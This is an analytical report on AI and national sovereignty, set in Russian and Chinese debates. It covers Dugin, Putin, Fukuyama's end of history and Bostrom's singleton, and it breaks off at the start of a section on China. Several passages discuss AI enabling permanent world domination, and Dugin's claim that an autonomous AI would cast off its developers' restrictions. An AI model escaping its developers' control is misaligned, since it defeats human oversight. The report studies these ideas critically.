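# National sovereignty, the Western liberal order and the future of AI

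## The claim and the ideas behind it

Debates about AI and national sovereignty concern who sets the terms of AI development: the companies that build it, the states that host those companies, an international body, or each country for itself. National sovereignty means a state's authority to set its own laws and policy without direction from other states or outside bodies. One position, stated most openly in Russia, is that the United States and its allies are building AI to reflect their own political system, and that only states willing to defend their sovereignty can keep that system from becoming the only one left. The Russian philosopher Alexander Dugin gave a short version of this argument at a forum in Moscow in February 2024. MEMRI's *Anti-Liberal Russian Philosopher Dugin At Multipolarity Forum* (2024) reproduces the speech, in which he said that the West allows only one line of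 development, and that it ends with AI and cyborgs displacing humanity.

The ideas behind this position are older than today's AI. Some come from a philosophy of history that runs from Hegel to the American political scientist Francis Fukuyama, in which the search for the best form of government can end. Others come from mathematicians and science-fiction writers who wondered what would happen once machines could improve themselves.

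### The claim in four steps

In plain words, the claim is that states resisting the Western liberal order will decide what advanced AI becomes. If they hold out, AI will serve many political systems. If they give way, it will serve one, permanently. Put like that it is partly a prophecy and partly a call to arms, and nobody can check either. But it depends on four propositions that people can check, at least in part:

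1. AI built in the West carries Western liberal values.
2. A state can escape those values by building AI of its own.
3. Several independent centres of power would restrain or redirect AI, instead of speeding up a common race.
4. Without such centres, advanced AI would fix one political order for good.

Someone can accept some of these ideas and reject the rest. They may think that models trained in California lean liberal and still doubt that a mid-sized economy can train a rival to them. An American who wants the democracies to reach advanced AI before China does can agree that AI may make one political order permanent, and that may be why he wants them to get there first. But the sovereigntist conclusion needs all four ideas. A state has nothing to escape if models carry no politics from their makers, and defenders of sovereignty may bring about what they fear if rival powers make each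 other hurry.

The evidence is uneven. Researchers can ask American and Chinese models the same political questions and compare the answers, and they can trace where a country's chips, data and engineers come from. The effect of rivalry is harder to measure because nobody can rerun the past few years with one competitor removed. There is almost no direct evidence on whether a political order could become permanent, so people argue from theory and the history of earlier regimes.

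### Sovereignty, the Western liberal order and multipolarity

France gave a clear example of sovereignty in 1966, when President Charles de Gaulle took French forces out of NATO's integrated military command and told the allies to remove their troops and headquarters from French soil. The other members disliked this but could not stop it. France stayed in the alliance and remained a liberal democracy, which shows that a country can assert its sovereignty and still belong to the West.

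The Western liberal order is the set of institutions, alliances and norms that the United States and its allies have led since 1945 and expanded after 1991. It favours liberal democracy, open markets and individual rights. The European Union's 2004 enlargement shows how it grows. Eight formerly communist countries, including Poland, joined that year. To enter, they had to have stable democratic institutions, the rule of law and a working market economy. Admirers point out that all eight chose to apply, while critics point out that only one political model was on offer, and both are right. The dispute over AI is somewhat similar, because a company or a bloc sets terms that nobody is forced to accept, but staying outside has disadvantages.

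Multipolarity means that power lies with several great states rather than with one or two, as it did in Europe after 1815, when Britain, France, Austria, Prussia and Russia were each too strong for any of the others to command. Russian and Chinese officials also use the word to demand that no one power set the rules for all. A world could be multipolar without fulfilling the hopes behind that demand. Five great powers might each have an AI industry, yet all build much the same systems for the same commercial and military reasons.

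### The end of history

The idea of one final political order has a respectable history in philosophy, though the philosophers who considered it mostly hoped for such an order. G. W. F. Hegel understood history as the story of human thought trying to make sense of itself and its world. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alexandre Kojève* explains that Hegel thought this history moved through division and reconciliation. The Athenians lived at ease with their city's customs until Socratic philosophy taught people to question them, and this separated the questioners from their community and from nature. People have since tried to repair such divisions through art, religion and philosophy, but each repair has opened new ones. This process can in principle finish, once people live by a shared morality that they have reached by reasoning.

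Alexandre Kojève, a Russian émigré who lectured on Hegel in Paris from 1933 to 1939, argued that the desire for recognition drives this process. By recognition he meant having one's worth acknowledged by others. In his account, two people first risk their lives to make each other concede their worth, until one fears death more than humiliation and submits. The winner becomes a master and the loser a slave. But the slave's recognition is worth little to the master, because the master does not respect him and the slave has no choice but to give it. Meanwhile, the slave learns to transform the world by working, and since he has every reason to dislike his position, he starts to imagine a different one. Recognition satisfies people only when it is mutual and free, so the struggle goes on until everyone recognises everyone else as an equal.

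Kojève thought that humanity had found the principle in the French Revolution. He dated the end of history to 1806, when Napoleon defeated Prussia at the Battle of Jena. Much remained to be done, including abolishing slavery and giving workers and women the vote, but he thought this meant extending principles that nobody could improve on. The result would be what he called the universal and homogeneous state, a worldwide order without masters, slaves or classes, in which the law grants each person equal recognition. He expected capitalism to provide the material plenty, and by 1948 he was presenting the United States as the economic model. He spent his later career as a French official and helped to design the European Economic Community.

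An order of this kind leaves little room for sovereign states with different basic principles, and a reader in Moscow or Beijing might reasonably see it as someone else's victory. Kojève had doubts about the people who would live in it. He reasoned that if struggle makes us human, the end of struggle is also the end of man in the proper sense, and what remains is a contented animal. Anti-liberal writers who warn today that liberalism leads to a post-human future have a similar worry, though Kojève's did not involve machines.

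In *Have We Reached the End of History?*, Fukuyama (1989) took up Kojève's idea as communism was losing its hold in the Soviet Union and China. He asked whether life under liberalism contains any fundamental contradiction that only a different political and economic system could resolve. He argued that fascism had died as an idea because it had led its followers to ruin. Communism rested on the conflict between capital and labour, which he thought Western societies had largely settled, and after the reforms of Deng Xiaoping and Mikhail Gorbachev, China and the Soviet Union no longer served as models of it. Religion offered a rival form of state only in the Islamic world, and it had little appeal to anyone else. He did not think nationalism revealed such a contradiction either, because most nationalist movements, he wrote, want independence from another group and have no programme for organising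 society once they have it.

If sovereignty amounts to a wish to be left alone, a government can resist Washington for decades without offering an alternative to liberal democracy, and Fukuyama's thesis survives. Defenders of the civilization-state say they offer more than that. They present their state as the embodiment of a whole civilization with its own values, which universal political standards do not bind. The American political scientist Samuel Huntington had laid the groundwork for this reply in *The Clash of Civilizations*, a rebuttal of Fukuyama. Dugin acknowledges a debt to the book, according to The European Conservative's *Rival Theories of Multipolarity*.

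It is hard to say how well the reply does by Fukuyama's own standard. He required only that countries stop claiming to represent different and higher forms of human society, not that they all become liberal. A civilization-state does claim to be different, but it claims authority over its own people and leaves the rest of the world to other civilizations. This claim is far smaller than what Marxism promised, but it is more than the bare desire for independence that Fukuyama quickly set aside.

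Three years later, in *The End of History and the Last Man*, Fukuyama (1992) tried to explain why history would have a direction. Part of his answer is modern science. Better technology wins wars, so any state that values its independence has to modernise, which he calls defensive modernisation. Science also opens the same possibilities of production to every country, and countries become more alike as they industrialise. They build a central state, urbanise, educate the whole population and organise work by function rather than by tribe or sect. But he says explicitly that none of this produces democracy. Meiji Japan, Bismarck's Germany and Singapore all combined advanced capitalism with authoritarian rule. To explain democracy, he turns again to the desire for recognition. As people become richer and better educated, they want a government that treats them as adults.

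On Fukuyama's reasoning, a state that fears domination has a very strong motive to adopt the dominant technology, and adopting it makes that state more like its rivals. This is a problem for the view that sovereign states will take AI in a new direction. His reasoning is equally a problem for the assumption that Western technology brings Western politics with it, because he thought people could run a modern economy for a long time without wanting, or getting, political freedom.

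Critics often attack Fukuyama for things he did not write. When they cited the Tiananmen Square crackdown and Iraq's invasion of Kuwait as proof that history was continuing, he answered that by "history" he had meant the development of the principles of government, and that he had never suggested that large and grave events would cease. In the 1989 text, he expected terrorism, a possible rise in ethnic violence, and wars among the states still "in history" and between those states and the rest. He did not expect Russia or China to become liberal in the foreseeable future. He thought the Soviet Union could follow Western Europe or "realize its own uniqueness and remain stuck in history", and he noticed that Russian ultra-nationalists believed in their cause with a passion the Marxists had lost.

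Even so, the cruder version circulated from the start. Soon after *The End of History?* (Fukuyama, 1989) appeared that summer, Margaret Thatcher's private secretary, Charles Powell, summarised its argument for her. In his paraphrase, the whole world was moving more or less rapidly to adopt liberal democratic ideas.

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 is hard to reconcile with one of Fukuyama's forecasts. He thought that large-scale conflict required large states still caught up in history, that such states seemed to be disappearing, and that conquest had lost all legitimacy since the defeat of Hitler. The invasion is weaker evidence against his thesis about ideas, because an army can seize territory without offering anyone a better form of government.

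Fukuyama called the end of history a very sad event, and suggested that centuries of boredom might be enough to get history started again. In the book he described this unease using Friedrich Nietzsche's term the "last man", who is comfortable, equal to everyone else and no longer striving for anything. He found this objection to liberal democracy stronger than the complaint from the Left that capitalism leaves people unequal. Liberalism's best-known advocate therefore shared its enemies' suspicion that it ends in a diminished human being.

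### The technological singularity and the singleton

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function stops behaving normally, for example by going to infinity. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), a critical study of predictions about long-term technological change, traces the political use of the word to the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam. In 1958 he wrote that progress seemed to be approaching a singularity beyond which human affairs as we know them could not continue. The statistician I. J. Good supplied the mechanism in 1965. A machine that is good enough at designing machines can improve itself, and the improved machine is even better at making improvements. After some number of rounds, the result is an intelligence explosion that leaves human abilities far behind.

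Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, wrote about a coming technological singularity in 1983. Ten years later, in a paper for NASA, he named three things that would drive it: steadily accelerating technology, an intelligence explosion, and the human desire for competitive advantage. Rivalry was therefore part of the theory decades before advanced models existed. Anyone who hopes that more competitors would mean more restraint has to explain why Vinge was wrong to think competition would drive the singularity.

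The idea has since taken many forms, and in 2013 the researcher Anders Sandberg set out nine overlapping versions. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* criticises this confusion and defines the singularity as a radical break in human history that begins with AIs comprehensively more intelligent than people. This report uses a narrower definition, in which the technological singularity is a supposed point at which AI improves itself so fast that nobody can predict what comes next. The definition says "supposed" because many technologists doubt that AI's self-improvement would accelerate in this way. The philosopher Nick Bostrom takes the possibility seriously, but has pointed out that reaching a "posthuman" condition requires present trends in technology to continue indefinitely.

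Very fast technical change does not by itself determine who governs, so the argument also needs another of Bostrom's ideas, the singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005), a note published in a philosophy journal in 2006, defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over the main features of its territory, including taxation. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart. It could contain a huge variety of people and groups pursuing their own ends, much as a liberal democracy does.

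Bostrom allows for a singleton that nobody sets up. If all advanced societies came to accept fundamentally the same values, he would count those values and the people who hold them as a single agency. Kojève's universal and homogeneous state looks much like this case. If history ended by general agreement, the result would be a singleton even though nobody had imposed it by conquest.

In the more alarming route, one agency makes a breakthrough in AI and gains a lead so large that it can stop everyone else from catching up. Bostrom later called such a lead a decisive strategic advantage, enough to make complete world domination possible. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) tightens the definition by requiring the leader to have an effective countermeasure to every move its opponents could make. A country can be years ahead in AI and still fall short of this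 standard if it cannot intercept a rival's nuclear missiles.

That paper also describes a multipolar future, in which no agent reaches such an advantage because some outside cause stalls development, such as international treaties that states conclude once they recognise the danger. Here, agreement between the states restrains development, rather than the mere existence of several powers.

Bostrom thought that a singleton would probably form one day, and he was not especially alarmed. A singleton could end arms races and solve other problems that separate states cannot, because they cannot trust each other to hold back. But he also gave what may be the best short case against one, and it does not depend on hostility to the West. When one state adopts a ruinous system, its neighbours may overtake it, its people may leave, and better-run countries nearby show what it could do instead. None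 of these remedies is available if a singleton goes wrong. It might also last forever, if surveillance and related technologies let it suppress every internal challenge.

Trying to create a singleton could also be dangerous. In *The Singleton Paradox*, Zweibelson (2023) applies the idea to military affairs and suggests that an AI singleton might either free the world from war or set off a catastrophic war between those who already have one and those still trying to build one.

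### The idea of a political singularity

Fukuyama's final order lasts because people can think of nothing better, whereas Bostrom's can last even if they do, as long as they lack the power to bring it about. If a government convinced that its principles were universally true gained a decisive lead in AI, it would no longer have to persuade anyone to accept them. In this report, a political singularity is the point after which advanced AI would let one political order become permanent in this way.

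The phrase has no agreed definition and belongs to no established school or author. Several writers have come close to it. Hype&Hyper's *The Real End of History*, a magazine essay, imagines a third world war whose victor uses AI, constant surveillance and behaviour prediction to make opposition impossible, and calls the result "a singularity of power". A forum post, *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, uses its own term for an earlier stage, the unstable period in which one nation might become able to disable the others' armed forces. *The End of History Envisioning the Economy at Technological Singularity* combines the same two traditions much more optimistically, as a question about utopia and the fair distribution of resources.

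According to the magazine essay, it does not yet matter whether China or the United States is more threatening, since all the major powers are moving towards the same kind of control. The sovereigntist claim tends to leave out this admission, which seems logically right. Fukuyama's case for thinking liberal democracy final rests on what satisfies people. An AI-backed order might instead be permanent because of surveillance and force, or, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests, because of AI supporters whose loyalty to a regime never wavers. None of these reasons favours liberals, so a Chinese order could become just as permanent as an American one, and a Russian who fears permanence as such ought to fear a Russian victory as well.

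The fear of a single world authority extends beyond critics of the West. Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* describes how the American investor Peter Thiel expects global tyranny to arrive through AI and climate regulation. Thiel calls this tyranny the Antichrist, and looks to military competition between states as the *katechon*, the force that in Christian tradition holds the Antichrist back. Shekhovtsov's *Antichrists and Empires* explains that Dugin uses the same two words, but his Antichrist is global liberal democracy and his katechon is Russia. The two men share a structure but disagree completely about who the villain is, which suggests that the dread of a final order comes before the politics.

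### Who leads in late 2026

As of October 2026, American companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lead in frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Chinese companies come next and are strongest in open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that others can run and modify them. Europe has serious developers, such as Mistral in France, and Sber and Yandex train models in Russia, but neither Europe nor Russia has a model that competes with the best American and Chinese ones. The contest at the frontier is therefore mainly between the United States and China, although thinkers in Russia make the sovereigntist claim most openly.

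## The Russian case: sovereignty as a defence against a single liberal, post-human future

Dugin makes the most ambitious Russian version of the sovereigntist claim. He argues that liberalism, taken to its conclusion, abolishes the human being, that AI will bring this about, and that only an intellectually independent civilization can refuse this future. President Vladimir Putin makes a narrower case about values, dependence and security, and someone could accept most of it without accepting any of Dugin's philosophy.

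### From the individual to the end of man

Dugin starts with a medieval dispute among theologians over whether general kinds exist. Realists held that "human being" names something real beyond individuals such as Peter and Paul, while nominalists held that only the individuals exist and "human being" is a label people attach to them. In The European Conservative's *The Great Awakening vs the Great Reset*, a sympathetic review of Dugin's 2021 book of that name, the philosophy teacher Michael Millerman explains that Dugin sees nominalism as the origin of liberal individualism. If only individuals are real, every group they belong to is a convention that people can dismantle. Cochrane, in *The Great Awakening vs The Great Reset*, quotes the passage in which Dugin traces this idea from England and the Protestant countries into the rest of modern life, where it became a private relation with God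 in religion, atomism in science and private property in the economy.

In Dugin's account, liberalism then dissolved these groups one after another. It loosened the hold of religion and class, and it defeated communism and fascism, the two ideologies that put a collective above the individual. Only gender and humanity remained. He says gender is now becoming a matter of choice, and humanity will be next, because belonging to a species is also a collective identity. Individuals will choose whether to be human, as they could already choose between faith and atheism. He therefore sees transhumanism, the project of using technology to go beyond the human body and mind, as liberalism's last stage.

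Dugin describes the resulting conflict as one between liberals and humanity, and denies that the West as such is the enemy. He reads the "Great Reset", a 2020 World Economic Forum plan, as an attempt to rescue globalisation, and calls the revolt against it the "Great Awakening". He includes Donald Trump's supporters, European populists, China and the Islamic world in this revolt, with Russia as the most important pole.

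The argument does raise a fair question for liberals. Millerman recalls the political philosopher Leo Strauss telling his students in 1960 that there can be no humanism without a fixed human nature. Anyone who thinks people may remake themselves however they like needs to explain why they should stop short of becoming something other than human, and some transhumanists would say they shouldn't.

But Dugin is too quick to conclude that an identity will be abolished once it is optional. A church can survive a law that lets people leave it. Nominalism doesn't support his conclusion either, since it is a theory about what exists, and someone who thinks "human being" is only a name can still care a great deal about the people it refers to. Liberals also usually say that people have rights because they are human, which gives them a reason to defend the category. Dugin's best reply is that an identity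 changes once people can give it up. A faith that people are born into becomes one preference among many, and the same could happen to being human. This is a serious point about what people lose when they gain choices, but it doesn't show that liberals will do away with human beings or that they would use AI to do it.

### One line of development, or seven

In his Moscow speech of February 2024, Dugin connected this history of ideas to world politics. He said the line of development that ends with AI displacing people belongs to a unipolar world that also permits only one political system, one economic model and one culture. His alternative is what he calls the heptarchy, an order of seven civilizations. According to MEMRI, he counts Russia-Eurasia, China and India as existing civilization-states, the collective West as another pole, and the Islamic world, sub-Saharan Africa and Latin America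 as civilizations that have yet to unite. Each has its own religion, values and direction, so in principle there could be seven answers to what technology is for. Dugin thinks this order is already taking shape, because six of the seven have members in BRICS, the group of large non-Western economies.

The claim that liberalism drives technology towards the post-human does not easily explain why China, whose government has never adopted liberal individualism, is among the fastest developers of AI. Fukuyama's simpler explanation is that states adopt whatever technology wins wars, regardless of what they believe about the individual. Dugin accounts for China by arguing that the West exported its way of thinking along with its science long ago.

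### AI as a colonial network

Dugin gave that answer in 2025, in a short essay called *AI and Colonialism*. He wrote that AI is a Western creation, not a universal one, and that it spreads Western meanings, goals and procedures through every society that uses it, like a colonial network. He thinks Russian models have the same problem, and dismisses GigaChat, the model built by the state-controlled bank Sber, as a clone of ChatGPT with a few extra restrictions to please the authorities.

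Maria Zakharova, the spokeswoman of Russia's foreign ministry, had already called for making AI sovereign and coined the word "imperAIalism" for the West's influence through it. Dugin adopts her word but thinks the problem began much earlier. He says Russia has borrowed its science, politics, culture and economy for about three hundred years, so Russians think with a mind that is not their own. He therefore argues that more chips and data would not produce a Russian AI unless Russia first recovered a Russian intellect.

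One small observation supports his view. In *Is Postmodernism the Most Appropriate Paradigm for Conceptualizing Postliberal Politics?* (2025), the Russian scholars Lukin and Korol, who trace postmodernism back to Nietzsche and Heidegger, report that OpenAI's GPT-4o listed eleven thinkers as the most important political postmodernists, most of them on the Left. Russia's GigaChat gave similar names, and they found the same blind spot in both models. However, both models may reflect the same academic literature, and a single question is weak evidence.

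No behaviour of a Russian model could count against Dugin's theory of the borrowed mind. He can call the model a clone if it answers like ChatGPT, and can say that borrowed minds built it even if it answers like an Orthodox theologian. The theory also implies that China has a borrowed mind, since it too borrowed Western science, yet in 2024 Dugin described China as a completely independent pole.

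Dugin's own experience with AI points the other way. His *Russia in the Age of AI Power*, published in early 2026, presents a manifesto that an AI system wrote for him. The manifesto adapts to Russia the ideas of *The Technological Republic*, a book by Alex Karp, head of the American data and defence company Palantir, and Nicholas Zamiska. It calls for an alliance between the state and its engineers, an AI model with a Russian worldview, and autonomous weapons. Dugin was delighted with it. He said the task was easy for the machine because Russian patriots had spent decades writing books and articles, and it drew on their ideas as something self-evident. If he is right, the supposedly colonial network can reproduce Eurasianism on request, without anyone first having to recover a sovereign intellect.

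He could reply that only the content was Russian. The machine kept the structure of Karp's American book and filled it with local material, replacing the Manhattan Project with Ivan the Terrible's artillery. That would be a good example of the import substitution he complains about, but it would also mean that his manifesto for Russian originality copies the structure of an American book.

In May 2026 Dugin gave yet another account in *The Philosophical and Civilizational Challenge of AI*, the transcript of a radio broadcast. He said that AI is enjoying a golden age in which it can still answer independently, while the West is starting to chain this free mechanical thinking to its own assumptions. But if the West still has to impose its assumptions on AI, then AI cannot have been a structure of Western thinking all along. The difference matters in practice because other developers can remove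 or replace filters that companies add to a model, whereas no Russian engineer could remove a Western bias in the very idea of AI.

### What Putin has said

Putin made his best-known remark on AI in September 2017, when he told Russian pupils that whoever leads in this field will become the ruler of the world (Meyer, *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*, 2017). He also called a monopoly strongly undesirable and promised that Russia would share its know-how (Associated Press, *Putin*, 2017). He was worried about a single winner from the beginning, though people often quote his remark as an ambition. He doesn't mention liberalism or culture in either report.

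Culture was central to Putin's argument by November 2023, when he spoke at AI Journey, Sber's annual conference in Moscow. He said Western search engines and generative models are selective and biased and sometimes "simply ignore and cancel Russian culture". According to The Independent, he explained that a machine given a creative task may solve it using only English-language data. The Associated Press, in *Vladimir Putin plans AI boost in Russia* (2023), reports that he also objected to the Western ethics in these tools, and Meduza's *‘Cancellation in the digital space’* (2023) reports that he wanted models rooted in Russia's traditional culture. This diagnosis is much more ordinary than Dugin's, and so is the remedy it suggests, which is to train models on more Russian text.

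Two years later, in November 2025, Putin described the stakes more broadly. He said language models produce so much new material that they can shape the "semantic space" of whole countries, and he called this a matter of state, technological and value-based sovereignty, TASS reported. *Russia's Putin calls for national AI task force* (Bryanski, 2025) describes the body he wanted to coordinate work on Russian models. In April 2026, according to www1.ru's *The Kremlin Discusses a Complete Transition to Sovereign AI* (2026), he linked AI to national defence and asked developers to fully train foundation models, the large general models that other products are built on, without relying on foreign algorithm libraries.

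His speech of 26 November 2026 contains the best argument in the official case. He said Russia must never again be in a position where someone presses a button and everything stops working. Pravda.ru's *Humanoid robots perform ballet for Putin and Kazakh President Tokayev in Moscow* (2026) quotes him recalling partners who "simply left" and abandoned an enterprise, evidently a reference to the Western companies that withdrew after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Russia brought that withdrawal on itself, but its dependence was real. A minister in Paris or New Delhi could make the same argument without taking any view of liberalism, because it assumes only that a foreign supplier can cut a customer off.

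His argument about values is weaker. He said that a model trained on foreign values quietly suggests them to millions of people and shapes their consciousness. In Argumenty i Fakty's *Русификация робота. Россия будет обучать ИИ традиционным ценностям*, he calls "subliminal learning" clear confirmation that foreign-trained AI forms its users' values. As he describes it, subliminal learning is one language model passing its traits and preferences, through data, to another model with a similar architecture. This does not confirm his claim, because people do not learn in that way. Chatbots may well influence what their users believe, but showing this takes experiments on users. The finding should worry Russian developers more than Russian readers, because a team that trains its model on a similar foreign model's output could import the foreign traits.

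Putin makes this case year after year at a conference run by Sber, which has its own AI model, GigaChat, to sell. In 2024 he toured the GigaChat stand with Sber's chairman, German Gref, before the main session, according to the Kremlin's *AI Journey international conference* (2024). In 2026 he asked the government for measures, including legislation, to speed up the adoption of Russian models. Sber's interest in a favoured home market gives it a reason to keep hosting him, though that doesn't make his argument false.

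Kommersant's *Путин призвал обучать ИИ-модели на отечественных ценностях* quotes Putin saying that Russia should not only preserve its identity but also prove the advantage of its values. In Dugin's account, by contrast, none of the seven civilizations needs to prove anything to the others. Claiming that one's values are better, and that others should come to see it, is rather close to the universalism that both men object to in the West, although Putin may mean persuasion by example.

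In the same speech Putin took back his 2017 remark, saying that the situation had changed radically and that even the newest generation of AI no longer guarantees technological superiority or lasting development. A country also has to reorganise its management, factories and social services around the technology. This is sensible economics, and it suits Putin because Russia has no frontier model. The argument also makes an American lead less frightening, and with it the prospect of one final political order. Six months before the speech, Dugin was still defending the earlier position, saying on the radio that whoever builds the foundations of AI will become "ruler of the world".

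### A pluriverse with a singularity in it

Artyom Lukin and Arthur Korol, political scientists in Vladivostok and Moscow, make a more optimistic version of the Russian case. They expect a "pluriverse" in which China, Russia, India and smaller states such as Iran and Singapore each live by their own idea of the good society, while trade and technology stay global. States may hope that others will copy them, but few will pressure them to, because Lukin and Korol think the age of universal ideologies is ending and even the West may tire of spreading its own. Individuals could move to a country that suits their values. As an example, they cite a 2024 Russian decree that helps foreigners who share Russia's traditional values move there.

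Lukin and Korol see no need to hold technology back. They think a technological singularity may be approaching, and that AI paired with quantum computers could produce things no human mind can explain. They expect people to respond with new kinds of religion and mysticism. In their view, androids will surpass human beings intellectually, and transhumanism will create both superheroes and supervillains. They count the post-human future that Dugin wants to prevent among the wonders of the coming age.

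They do not explain why the pluriverse would survive the singularity. Many civilizations can coexist only while none can overrule the others, and a technology beyond human understanding seems likely to upset that balance. Their freedom to move also fits badly with Dugin's philosophy. Someone who picks Russia from a list of countries because its values suit her has made her civilization optional, which is what Dugin accuses liberals of doing to religion and gender.

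### Nick Land, the anti-liberal who welcomes the machines

In October 2025 Dugin debated Nick Land, an English philosopher whom the American investor Marc Andreessen has called a patron saint of his techno-optimism. At Warwick University in the 1990s, Land helped to found accelerationism, the view that nobody can stop technological capitalism and that people should speed it up. In 1994 he wrote that nothing human would make it out of the near future. According to The New World's *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI*, Land says he and Dugin share a contempt for modern liberalism as "a globalist, universalist, moralistic monster".

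They also agree on where universalism came from. Land told Sobchak that it is a by-product of empire (*In conversation with Nick Land, the ‘father of accelerationism’*). He said the English built trading networks and settlements, then needed a universal story to hold so many different peoples together. But he also said he likes liberalism, meaning the older English tradition of law, procedure and dispersed power. He thinks mass immigration endangers that tradition, a fear that The New World connects to his views on racial difference.

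Dugin and Land expect much the same future from AI, but Dugin opposes it and Land welcomes it. Land has long held that capitalism is itself a form of AI and that human beings will become irrelevant to it. He advises cooperating with this process rather than resisting it. His view partly supports Dugin's, because a Western thinker agrees that the process ends without us. But Land despises liberal universalism and greatly admires China's mixture of capitalism and authoritarian rule, a system that is both strongly sovereign and non-Western. Rejecting liberal universalism therefore does not by itself protect human beings from machines. Dugin could answer that Land represents Western modernity with its morality removed, but he would then be stretching "liberalism" to include one of its best-known enemies, making the term too broad to explain much.

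### Fearing AGI and demanding it

Putin set up a presidential commission on AI in February 2026. Commenting on it in *The Philosophical Front of AI*, Dugin wrote that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is very near and implies the replacement of humanity, and that Russia, as a sovereign civilization-state, must of course develop its own technology in this field. By May he believed that AGI had already arrived. In his judgement, models such as Claude and Gemini had improved from the level of a doctoral candidate to that of a professor within a few months. He also cited the biologist Richard Dawkins, who he said had concluded that Claude was an intelligent being.

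Dugin warns that AI will replace humanity, yet he asks his own government to build it, which seems strange. He defends this by comparing AI with nuclear weapons, which he thinks are no more important and perhaps less so. Soviet leaders could believe that the atomic bomb was a horror and still want one, because the alternative was to live at the mercy of a country that had it. Many Americans reason this way about China and AI, and the fact that a Russian nationalist makes the argument is no reason to dismiss it.

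The comparison with nuclear weapons fails because a warhead stays in its silo until someone launches it, whereas Dugin himself doubts that anyone can control AI. He said in May that if AI becomes autonomous, it will instantly cast off the restrictions that Western developers are now imposing. Presumably it would cast off Russian restrictions just as quickly. If so, a Russian AGI would not deter anybody and would just be another machine that might replace humanity.

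Dugin could also reply that an AGI might not threaten people if its builders had a different idea of what a person is. This reply suits his philosophy better and would explain why he puts sovereign thought before sovereign AI, but he has not described what such a machine would do differently. The manifesto that pleased him calls for military forecasting, cyber defence, digital identity and autonomous weapons, and explicitly for companies similar to Palantir. So far his answer to what AI is for closely resembles the Pentagon's, although he is right that a government should ask that question before it spends a fortune on AI.

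### The sovereignty of Ukraine

In his 2024 speech, Dugin said, "We are fighting in Ukraine not against Ukrainians but against the unipolar world," and presented the invasion as Russia's refusal to sacrifice its sovereignty. But Ukraine is also a sovereign state. Majorities in every region voted for independence in 1991, and Russia pledged to respect its borders in 1994. Dugin's heptarchy has seven members, compared with 193 in the United Nations, so most countries, including Ukraine, have no place of their own in it. He defends the right of civilizations to govern themselves, which conflicts with national sovereignty whenever a country wants to leave the civilization to which someone else has assigned it.

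Dugin's side would say that Ukraine gave up its sovereignty when it turned to the West, so fighting Ukraine means fighting the hegemon behind it. This assumes that Russians reject the West freely but Ukrainians are drawn to it by manipulation. Dugin's side could reply more candidly that only great powers are really sovereign. Lukin and Korol hint at something similar when they distinguish "real" from "nominal" sovereignty, and many Western scholars would accept it as a description of how the world works. But then sovereignty belongs to whoever is strong enough to keep it, and Russia would have no grounds to complain if a country with better AI treated it as it has treated Ukraine.

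If Moscow supplied the AI models for the whole of "Russia-Eurasia", and Ukrainians who used them read that their country had always belonged to Russian civilization, they could repeat Putin's 2023 speech almost word for word, with Russia in the place of the West. If anything, this strengthens smaller countries' reasons for wanting their own models, because they have more than one large power to worry about. It does not show that American models are neutral.

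### Sovereignty as a way of steering others

Asmolov (2026), in *The rise of AI sovereignty*, examines how the Russian argument affects other countries' policies. He uses the Soviet idea of reflexive control, shaping an adversary's perceptions so that it chooses, apparently freely, to do what suits you. He finds that Putin's public statements present AI as a tool of power and domination, a Western threat to culture, and a means of making the state efficient. Together, these presentations apply the logic of the nuclear contest to AI and make it a matter of survival, leaving ethics and rights in the background. He argues that governments that accept this view will favour rules built around security and state control, which authoritarian states prefer.

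Putin's speeches fit the description well, but they are weaker evidence of his intentions, since a leader who sincerely feared Western AI would say much the same things as one trying to manipulate the debate. They also cannot show that anyone abroad was persuaded. Brazil or India might want control over its own data because of its experience with foreign companies, regardless of anything Russia said. Asmolov allows for this, and his analysis aims partly to help separate the legitimate concerns of the Global South from authoritarian influence.

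A Russian official could make the same charge against Washington, which also tells other governments how to think about AI and would like them to reach conclusions that suit it. This is normal in diplomacy, and a self-interested argument can still be correct, as the worry about the "button" is. In 2026 Putin retreated from "ruler of the world" and told his audience that leading in AI does not bring domination, which also complicates Asmolov's first category.

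### How much does Dugin matter?

Journalists have called Dugin "Putin's brain" and "Putin's Rasputin". Lukin and Korol describe him as Russia's "number one philosopher", and Millerman sees Dugin's language in what Putin and Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov say about multipolarity and about a West intent on finishing Russia off. MEMRI notes that Zakharova, like Dugin, spoke at the 2024 forum, and that Lavrov took part in the opening of a related congress the next day. Dugin's radio programme is on Sputnik, a state outlet.

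The best evidence against Dugin's influence is his own public criticism of Russian officials, which an adviser with real access would hardly need to make. In February 2026 he complained that technocrats ran the AI commission and that it had no philosophers apart from Defence Minister Andrey Belousov. In May he was harsher, saying on the radio that the officials lined up before the president showed no trace of deep thought. He described Russia as a monarchy in which one man thinks, surrounded by people who cannot pick up and develop his thoughts.

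Policy has not followed Dugin either, since the state backs the models that he calls clones. In November 2026, according to TASS's *IN BRIEF*, Putin said that it would soon be impossible to live without AI, welcomed it as a way around Russia's shortage of workers, and warned against excessive bans. Sputnik's *Russia Will Strive to Ensure That AI Adoption More Widespread* (2026) adds that he ordered the development of nuclear power plants to supply it. Putin and Dugin share a vocabulary of civilization, values and sovereign thinking, but Putin could have found most of it in the Slavophile and Eurasianist writers whom Dugin also read.

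## The Chinese case: each state governs its own AI, under rules agreed by all

China's leaders object as much as Russia's to one power setting the rules for everyone, but they do not share Dugin's dread of AI. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, set a target of more than 70 per cent adoption of new smart devices and AI agents by 2027, and more than 90 per cent by 2030. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai, his first time attending, according to DW. China Daily's *Xi says AI presents opportunities, governance challenges* (2026) reports that he described an unusually vigorous period of innovation, with great opportunities as well as problems of governance.

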